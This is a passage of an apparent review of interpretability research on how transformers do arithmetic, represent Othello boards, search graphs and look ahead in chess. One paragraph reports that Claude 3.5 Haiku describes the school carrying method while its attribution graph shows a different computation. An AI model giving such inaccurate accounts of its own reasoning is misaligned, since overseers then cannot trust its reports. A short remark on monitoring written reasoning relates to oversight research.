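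In the later feed-forward layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were sufficient. Nikankin and colleagues treated each neuron as a key and a value, as Geva and colleagues had done. They checked which problems activated each neuron and which numbers it promoted, and sorted the neurons into several types of heuristic.

| Type of heuristic | Example of what activates the neuron |
|---|---|
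| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same (in subtraction, the neuron promotes 0) |
| Several results | The result is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 (division only) |

The researchers counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the heuristic predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic. The threshold is fairly lenient, because the researchers could compare each neuron with many possible ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

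When the model computes 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron responds to results ending in 8, a third responds to results with a 5 in the tens place, and each of the three adds one point to the score of every number that fits its pattern.

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | 5 in the tens place | Total |
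|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 258 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The three neurons single out 158 only when they act together. The real model combines many more neurons, whose effects differ in size. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers instead of promoting answers directly.

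If this account is right, disabling a heuristic should mainly affect the problems it applies to. Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one heuristic at a time, such as those that respond when the first number is even. Accuracy on the matching problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other problems. Accuracy on the matching problems didn't fall to zero, partly because each problem also activates other heuristics. In another test, they worked out which heuristics should apply to a particular problem and disabled the neurons that best fitted them. This reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

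These two tests are better evidence than the 91% figure because they show that a neuron's label predicts which problems the model will get wrong without that neuron. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a bag of heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

### Where the rules fail and how they develop

Llama3-8B answered 97% of the additions correctly but only 84% of the multiplications. GPT-J answered only 23% of the additions and 9% of the subtractions correctly. To find out why Llama3-8B makes mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems it got right with 50 it got wrong. The model had relevant heuristics for both sets, and if anything, slightly more of its neurons should have applied to the problems it got wrong. But on those problems, the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was a little smaller, either because some didn't respond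 when they should have or because they promoted the right answer too weakly.

The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training, from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. The heuristics in the finished model appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, neurons that kept their role to the end provided on average 79% of the heuristics' contribution to performance. Disabling the 25 best-matching neurons in each layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero at every stage. So the model doesn't seem to have switched to heuristics from some other method, at least after step 23,000.

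All four models store many two- and three-digit numbers as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently, since the methods people learn at school depend on separating the digits.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether three Llama-3 models use different heuristics when the same question is written as an equation, a word problem or Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and disabling them damaged performance in each. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the same multiplications still varied by format, from 65% in word problems to 75% in equations and 97% in code.

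When the model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, the researchers copied the activity of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. The result shows that later layers can use these neurons' activity in either format. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activity may already have contained the answer.

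### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used transcoder features and attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in 2024, completed "36+59=". The model processed the problem along two paths at the same time.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9 activate a feature for adding two such numbers, which activates a feature for a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95.

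The rough estimate therefore doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than five still identifies the right one. The model never has to carry a 1 explicitly, because the size estimate already includes its effect.

Lindsey and colleagues aptly call the feature for 6 + 9 a "lookup table" feature. There are only 55 pairs of single digits if order doesn't matter, so a model can easily memorise all their sums. The table supplies one step of a larger procedure, and the 6 + 9 feature works for any pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9.

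The same feature is active in text that does not look like arithmetic. In one astronomical table, an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared around 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998, which ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. This is good evidence that the original model uses the feature to add final digits.

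The result can also be an intermediate step. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but they also activate features that lead to 27 when other features indicate that a multiplication follows.

When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the attribution graph for its answer contained the same two paths as before. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add through a separate part of the same training, so its explanation need not match its method. A model's description of its own method is poor evidence of which method it used.

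Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples from their successes. They say their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model does.

### Adding by rotation

Very small networks can learn an exact algorithm for a different kind of addition, called modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, for example, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This addition can be done with angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock.

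Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this on a "clock" with 113 hours. They then worked out its method in unusual detail. The network first turns each number into an angle, which it represents by a sine and a cosine. If w is the angle for one hour, the number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two inputs using the standard identities

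cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

which give the angle of the sum. The final matrices then give each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

This score is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. With only one value of w, some wrong answers would score as high as 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five values of w, which correspond to clocks whose hands move at different speeds. A wrong answer that scores close to 1 on one clock usually scores badly on another.

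The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got nearly all of these right but failed on the rest, because it had not yet learned the algorithm. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose abruptly to almost 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

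The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the rotation circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. Accuracy jumped only in this last stage, after the circuit had formed. The researchers used weight decay, a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero, and the network did not grok without a penalty of this kind. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes the process as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one.

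### Do language models add this way too?

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a similar method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J was right 80.5% of the time on these, far more often than on the wider range Nikankin and colleagues tested.

The models represent a number by its position on a straight line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The position on the line gives the number's size. The position on the circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit, so 36 is in the same place as 6. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase.

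In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn this into scores, or logits, for possible answers. To check that the model uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark took a vector for one of the two numbers and transplanted it into a run with a different number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the answer that matches the transplanted number by 8.34. Transplanting a reconstruction based only on the helix's nine coordinates raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13.

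The helix explained other tasks less well than addition, and it did worse than the statistical summary on dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. So models probably represent numbers in other ways too, and the trigonometric account applies mainly to addition.

### One mechanism at two levels

Although they studied two of the same models, Nikankin and colleagues say there is no single algorithm, while Kantamneni and Tegmark say they have found one. Much of what they found is still compatible. A neuron that responds whenever the result ends in 5 is both a digit-pattern heuristic and a neuron that reads one point on the circle that repeats every ten. Range neurons could similarly read the line or the largest circle. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit both descriptions, since one finds the result's approximate size and the other finds its last digit.

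The two accounts also explain different things. Many of the important neurons respond to a property of the result, such as being between 150 and 180, which the network must compute from 226 and 68. Listing these neurons does not explain how it does so, but the helix offers an explanation, at least for addition. Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like representations matter, but they regard them as part of a larger mechanism, along with many heuristics that use them.

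The choice of description can also make a network look messier than it is. Researchers who examined small networks trained on modular multiplication found a mixture of frequencies and suspected a less orderly method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong mathematical tool. On a clock with seven hours, every number except zero is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so multiplying them gives 3⁵, which is 5. The networks multiply by adding exponents, using the same rotation method as for addition.

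Researchers still disagree about how exact and general the procedure is. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, as it added three ten-digit numbers. The model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to anticipate the carry from columns it has not reached yet. For 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Measured in hundreds, these come to 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1.

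Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity on a continuous scale, with some noise, and then rounds it down. If the true value is 1.51, a small error doesn't change the result, but if it is 1.98, the same error can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit one too high. This explains why many of the model's wrong digits are off by exactly one, and why errors are concentrated where the quantity is close to a whole number. On this account, the model follows something close to the school method but performs one of its steps approximately. Most of the evidence comes from reading the model's activity with probes, so it does not establish that the model rounds in this way.

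Good representations of numbers also do not guarantee a general method. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a small Llama model given extra training in arithmetic. Probes could read the last digit of each number from the model's activity, but hardly ever the last digit of the sum. Improving the model's representations did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

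*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that one network could also use both heuristics and exact computation. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers still have no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

### What Othello-GPT learned

The same dispute arose over a network that plays a board game. In Othello, each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Its developers trained it on lists of random legal moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal next moves with over 99% accuracy.

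One explanation is that the network works out where the discs are and then applies the rules, which would mean it has a model of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) recount the evidence in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Simple probes for whether a square was black, white or empty had error rates above 20%. But probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were more than 99% accurate from the end of layer four. When researchers changed the network's activity along the directions these probes had found, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

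A probe might do fairly well just by tracking who played on each square, ignoring any later changes in the discs' colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the probes with baselines that ignore these changes. It found that the evidence for a model of the board is strongest when the probes distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white.

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 essay, accepts that the network represents the board and examines how it works out the board and which moves are legal. For example, when a disc has just been placed on A4, with B4 and C4 already occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the mistake. Of the 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, individual neurons in three of the layers recognised about three-quarters almost perfectly.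 Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because the corners are rarely playable early on. The essay's best guess is that the network uses only many independent heuristics, but it does not rule out a compact algorithm as well.

Singh and colleagues then automatically fitted short logical rules to the neurons. In layer 5, these rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When the researchers replaced neurons like these with the rules, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. They also disabled the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal. On squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell almost to zero in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8% where a different pattern did. The neurons do what their rules describe, but in most cases the network evidently had other ways to recognise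 the move.

One commenter on the 2024 essay argued that a collection of local rules can itself be an algorithm. An electronic circuit can add two numbers in a few steps by doing many simple checks at once, but someone who examined one check at a time would see no sign of an algorithm. The commenter's test is whether a short description could generate all the rules. The helix comes close to providing such a description for adding numbers below 100, but nobody has found one for everything that language models do with numbers.

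Another commenter noted that the obvious way to work out an Othello board is to replay the game, which can take 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. A large set of parallel rules may therefore be close to the best method available to it.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as a network that represents the board but still relies on unreliable shortcuts. The consistency of that representation seems to depend on the training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a comparison in which a network trained on random games passed tests of whether it represented the board coherently, while one trained on games between human champions failed them. The paper explains that a network learns the structure of the game only as far as its training data require.

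## Can a transformer search through possibilities before it writes anything?

A network can work out a sum or an Othello position by applying many small rules in parallel. Finding a route is harder to split up this way, because the options at each step depend on where the previous step ended.

Computer scientists describe route-finding with graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) with connections between them (edges). Graphs make good tests because researchers can generate new ones endlessly and label the nodes at random, so a network gains nothing by storing answers. They also know exactly how many steps ahead the network has to look to choose its first move. In most of the experiments below, the network receives a shuffled list of edges, a start node and a goal node, and has to output the next node on a path between them without writing out intermediate steps.

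### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

Suppose one-way streets run from the station to the market, then to the bridge, the museum, the park and finally the hospital. A network could start at the hospital and go back one street per layer, finding the park, the museum, the bridge, the market and then the station. This takes five layers, so in a network with only five, the method fails on a route of six streets.

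The network can reach much further by joining stretches it has already found. At first, each place's position stores only the place before it. In the first layer, the hospital's position fetches what the park's position has stored, so it now reaches back two streets to the museum. Every other position does the same at the same time, so the museum's position now reaches back two streets to the market. In the next layer, the hospital's position fetches the museum's stretch and reaches back four streets to the market. A third layer could extend this to eight streets, which is more than is needed here. After five layers, the limit is 32 streets instead of five.

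This works because attention can link any two positions in the text. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) points out that a transformer is not limited to passing information along the edges of the graph.

Even doubling has a limit. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't determine whether two nodes are connected in graphs of every size, unless standard conjectures in complexity theory are false. But the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so an input twice as long needs only a few more layers. Widening the network instead is impractical, because its width would have to grow faster than any fixed power of the length. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, identifies depth as the main limit on how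 many reasoning steps a model can take without writing them out.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give an exact design for a network that looks ahead by doubling. The network runs a depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, and backs up from a dead end to try another branch. Before writing down each move, it checks whether any unvisited neighbour of the current node can reach the goal within a certain distance. If one can, it moves to that neighbour. Otherwise it makes an ordinary depth-first move.

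With k layers, where k is at least 3, the check covers routes of up to

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps, including the move to the neighbour. That is 9 steps for a network with six layers and 129 for one with ten. The first two layers record the edges and gather each node's neighbours, the last layer chooses the move, and each of the k − 3 layers in between doubles the distance.

Ma and Sojoudi provide computer-checked proofs of their results, but this result only concerns what a network can represent, because they set the parameters by hand. They also let every position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, which the usual kind of language model can't do. The check only returns yes or no, so the network may choose a neighbour that leads to the goal by a longer route than necessary.

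### Working backwards through a tree

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a small network that had learned to find the path from a tree's root to a goal node. A tree is a graph whose branches never rejoin, so there is exactly one such path. They trained the network, which had six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters, on 150,000 random trees with 16 nodes each. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the whole path correctly 99.7% of the time. At every fork, it had to determine in a single forward pass which branch led to the goal.

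The network works backwards from the goal. The attention head in the first layer copies the start of each edge to the position of the edge's end, like a previous-token head. The network also copies the goal to the last position. Each later layer can then go one step up the tree, using what Brinkmann and colleagues call a deduction head. This works like an induction head in reverse: it finds the edge that ends at the current node and copies the node where that edge starts. The network has one layer for recording edges and five for climbing, so it can go back five steps.

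The evidence for this is unusually strong. Probes could read a whole edge from the position of its end almost perfectly after the first layer, but hardly at all before it. To test whether the network used the mechanism, the researchers applied causal scrubbing, which replaces a component's activity with activity from another input that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, the head in layer 3 should write the node two steps above the goal, so its output should be interchangeable between two trees that have the same node in that place, even if they differ elsewhere. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all its performance after such swaps.

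To find longer paths, the network also works backwards from other nodes. It stores the resulting stretches at positions it doesn't otherwise use, such as commas, then joins them to the stretch that ends at the goal. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activity at these positions with activity from another tree, predictions hardly changed for paths of up to five steps but got much worse for longer ones.

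As a fallback, the last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children that aren't dead ends. This heuristic is useful when the goal is too far away for the small network's exact procedure to reach, because a dead end can't be on the way to the goal.

Under the narrow definition, backward chaining on a tree isn't really search, because every node except the root has only one node above it. A network that starts at the goal therefore never has alternatives to compare. It follows a fixed algorithm that relies on the tree's structure. Brinkmann and colleagues also analysed the network only on trees whose edges were listed from the bottom up, although they had trained it on shuffled lists.

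### Spreading out from every node

Graphs in which paths can rejoin lack this convenience, since several edges may lead into the same node. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on such graphs with up to 41 nodes.

Ordinary random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them was unreliable on problems needing five steps, even though it had seen some in training. The researchers therefore designed graphs in which common shortcuts didn't help and problems needing each amount of look-ahead were equally common. A network trained on 883 million of these examples was almost perfect on every type of graph they tested.

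To find out how the transformer worked, the researchers changed one attention link at a time and kept the links that affected the answer. They then altered node names and positions in the input to see what information each link depended on, and pieced together the computation for each of 2,000 inputs. For almost all of these, they found a version of the merging method, in which each node's position stores a set of nodes it can reach and each layer combines these sets. They found no such pattern in an untrained network.

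The network often merged smaller sets than it could have, so its reach did not double at every layer. This may explain why a network trained on problems with up to 12 steps of look-ahead could also solve problems with 13 or 14, but no more, though six layers of perfect doubling would have been enough for far longer routes.

This is closer to search in the narrow sense than backward chaining is. If the start has three neighbours and the network stores the set of nodes each one can reach, it has information about three candidate moves and can check which one leads to the goal, though the check doesn't produce a score. The sets can also list the nodes that lead to a given node, in which case the network may need only the goal's set.

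Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 random starting points for each graph size, and the share that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. When they fixed the graph size at 31 nodes and varied the number of parameters, bigger networks reached a partial solution sooner, but there was no clear relation between a network's size and how much training it needed to solve the task fully. Letting the networks write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but they still struggled as the graphs grew.

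The researchers generated new examples throughout training, so a shortage of data can't be the reason. The remaining possible cause is the training process, though they did not establish what goes wrong. They also did not rule out that much larger networks would succeed.

### Why training can miss a simple method

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found a much simpler task that training fails to teach. In a path-star graph, several arms of equal length extend from a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The network has to write the path from the centre to the goal. The only real choice is the first node, which is easy to find by starting at the goal and following the arm back.

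The networks tested didn't learn to do this. With five arms, they were right about 20% of the time, no better than picking an arm at random. This was true of a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained model GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a different kind of network.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way language models are trained, which is to predict each token from the correct text before it. Once the network has seen the first node of the correct arm, it can find each later node by looking up a single edge. It soon learns to predict every node except the first this way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. When they supplied a randomly chosen first node, the networks followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

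The network can then learn to work backwards only from predicting the first node, and getting part of the method right doesn't reduce its errors. Suppose the backward method takes four lookups and training has ten possible operations to try for each. Of the 10,000 combinations, only the one with all four operations right reduces the network's errors. This is an example of the problem that Hubinger and colleagues called reachability.

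The networks could represent the solution, since even the ones trained from scratch learned it when the researchers had them write the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre. Changing the training objective can also help. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens was the only one tested that solved stars with five arms of length five. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective.

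Bachmann and Nagarajan suspected that the same flaw would affect harder tasks, such as writing stories whose endings depend on earlier events. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, thinks this goes much too far. Frydenlund confirmed that an eight-layer transformer fails on stars with as few as nine nodes, but found several small changes that each let it succeed with ordinary next-token training: placing the goal anywhere along an arm instead of always at the end, varying the length of the arms, hiding some of the correct path during training, or training on trees.

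All of these changes give the network easier versions of the same problem. It can learn to go back two steps before it has to go back four, so partial progress reduces its errors. This also helps explain why Saparov and colleagues succeeded on a similar task, since their training graphs required many different amounts of look-ahead. Some of the changes leave the Clever Hans cheat available, so the cheat can't be the only obstacle.

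In another experiment, Frydenlund had the network first list the two ends of every arm, which required it to follow each arm but not to choose between them. The network still solved the task in only 4 of 80 trials. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is following a chain of edges internally, and that choosing between arms adds little difficulty. None of the fixes worked well on larger graphs, and Frydenlund warns against treating graph tasks as a stand-in for search in general.

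Training can also fail because the examples are too hard. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell which nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. The model learns an exact method for doing this only if most of the training graphs are within that limit. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a crude heuristic based on how many edges each node has. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, standard transformers learned the exact method too.

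Ma and Sojoudi prove that a network can learn depth-first search through training, but their proof covers a far more restricted network than their ten-layer example. This network has only two layers, and they fix the first by hand and train only the parts of the second that determine where it attends. The network writes out every move, including each retreat from a dead end, and the training data include the correct next move at each step. All the data come from relabelled copies of one small graph, in which a short chain leads to a junction with several dead ends and no path reaches the goal. The search must therefore try every branch and back out of each one.

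From a suitable starting point, the network's errors then shrink towards zero on every graph with the same number of nodes. In an experiment with 16 nodes, Ma and Sojoudi found that the network eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 test positions. But the network carries out this search in writing, so the result does not show that training would produce the extra layers that look ahead internally.

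### How far language models get

Pretrained language models may already have learned something useful about following chains. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling*, using star graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 arms. A model had to name the first node on the path from the centre to the goal without writing any other nodes, so it could not use the Clever Hans cheat. The depth of a graph is the number of edges from the centre to the goal. They trained a fresh copy of each model for each combination of depth and number of arms, so that no model could learn from easier problems first. The exception was GPT-5.4, which they could not train.

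| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (8 layers, 1.6 million parameters) | Trained from scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Further training on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Further training on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Further training on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Further training on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Further training on 100 graphs | 5 |
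| GPT-5.4 (hidden reasoning switched off) | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small transformer's success at depth 3 doesn't contradict Frydenlund, because the shortest arms in Frydenlund's graphs had four edges. The transformer still failed at depth 4 when given 16 or 32 layers, so a lack of layers doesn't explain the failure. Larger models did better on graphs with many arms. The small transformer failed with ten arms even at depth 3, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved those graphs perfectly.

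Depth improved much less with size, although the comparison is imperfect because the larger models were trained on far fewer graphs. At the limit, depth 5, Qwen 3-32B was almost perfect with four or five arms but no better than chance with two, three or ten. Two arms should be easier than five, so luck may affect whether training finds the method.

GPT-5.4's figure of seven means only that its answers were detectably better than guessing. Without solved examples, its limit was five. GPT-5.4 was the newest model in the study, and later models may do better.

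Models that trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight never did better than chance. Yet some models that trained only on depth 5 could solve graphs up to depth 8. They could represent a method for the deeper problems, but training on those problems alone did not lead them to it. The small network in Saparov and colleagues' study, which trained on a mixture of depths, looked further ahead than any of these language models, but its attention could run in both directions, which makes route-finding easier. Ordinary text also contains problems of many depths, so experiments that train on a single depth may understate what language models could learn from more varied data.

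Xu and colleagues suggest that such limits would help people who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning, because a model would have to write down any long plan. When the researchers trained the language models to write out each node on the way back from the goal, the models easily handled depths of 20.

The errors are some evidence of what the models do internally. When Qwen 2.5-7B faced graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes on the correct arm but too far from the centre. A model that started at the goal and ran out of steps on the way back would make this kind of error. In the small transformer, attention moved along the correct arm from the goal towards the centre as the layers progressed, at least on graphs with four or five arms. Xu and colleagues observed these patterns but did not intervene on them. If the models do work backwards,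 they never consider a second arm, so even a perfect score on star graphs would not show that they compare candidates.

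## Do game-playing networks look ahead?

A network can solve a star graph without comparing options, but a chess player usually has about thirty legal moves to compare, and the best one depends on how the opponent replies. Researchers have therefore tested for look-ahead in networks that play chess and the puzzle game Sokoban. These networks are not language models, so the findings are only indirect evidence about them. But look-ahead is easier to test for in games than in prose, because a chess program can work out the best sequence of moves from a position, and nobody can do that for the next page of a novel. Researchers can then look for those moves inside the network.

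### Strong chess without a search program

Traditional chess engines such as Stockfish examine enormous numbers of move sequences before each move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could learn to play without this search. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in each position. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these 15 billion estimates.

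In fast online games against humans, the transformer reached an Elo rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think this label overstates the network's strength. Online ratings are well above those from games played in person, and nobody has tested such a network in slow games. The same transformer scored only 2299 in a tournament against other programs.

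The transformer still plays chess far too well to be a strict lookup table. Almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data. The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 test puzzles, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in its training data.

Ordinary software runs the transformer once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The complete system therefore performs a search one move deep, but this search takes place outside the network. Ruoss and colleagues did not examine how the network arrives at each value.

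They also compared several systems with and without tree search.

| System | Tree search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move-suggesting network only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move-suggesting network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
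| Transformer with 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Adding tree search raises Leela Chess Zero's rating by 566 Elo points and AlphaZero's by 693. A player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. So any search these networks do internally is a poor substitute for an actual search program.

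### A future move inside Leela

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that combines a neural network with tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the network that suggests moves, without the tree search. From here on, "Leela" means this network alone. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that chooses a move in a single forward pass.

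Leela treats each of the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats a token, so every square has its own residual stream. Attention can run between any two squares. At the end, Leela scores each possible move using the vectors at the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that Leela might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

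Many positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers selected ones that probably do. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves, counting each player's turn as one move. They discarded the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, then those that Leela itself could not, which left about 22,500.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move only makes sense because of the rook move that follows. If Leela looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

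The researchers tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the position slightly, for example by removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network, since simple heuristics would probably work the same way in both networks. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing its activity at one square in one layer with the activity from the altered position.

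In layer 10, copying the activity at the third move's landing square (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to lowering its probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers also recorded the largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square because both were bound to matter. That effect averaged only 0.55, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

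The information has to get from h4 to g6 to affect the first move, and one attention head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often carries it. A head in Leela has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

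Other heads seem to compute the effects of future moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the third move was a rook move, for instance, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook landed, except back to the square it came from. This kind of intervention lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

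The researchers also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square from Leela's activity, given where the first move lands. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters. The interventions show that Leela also uses the information it represents at that square.

Leela therefore looks ahead, at least in these puzzles, which are unusually favourable cases. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with only 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares it with other lines, so their results are evidence of look-ahead but not of search in the narrow sense.

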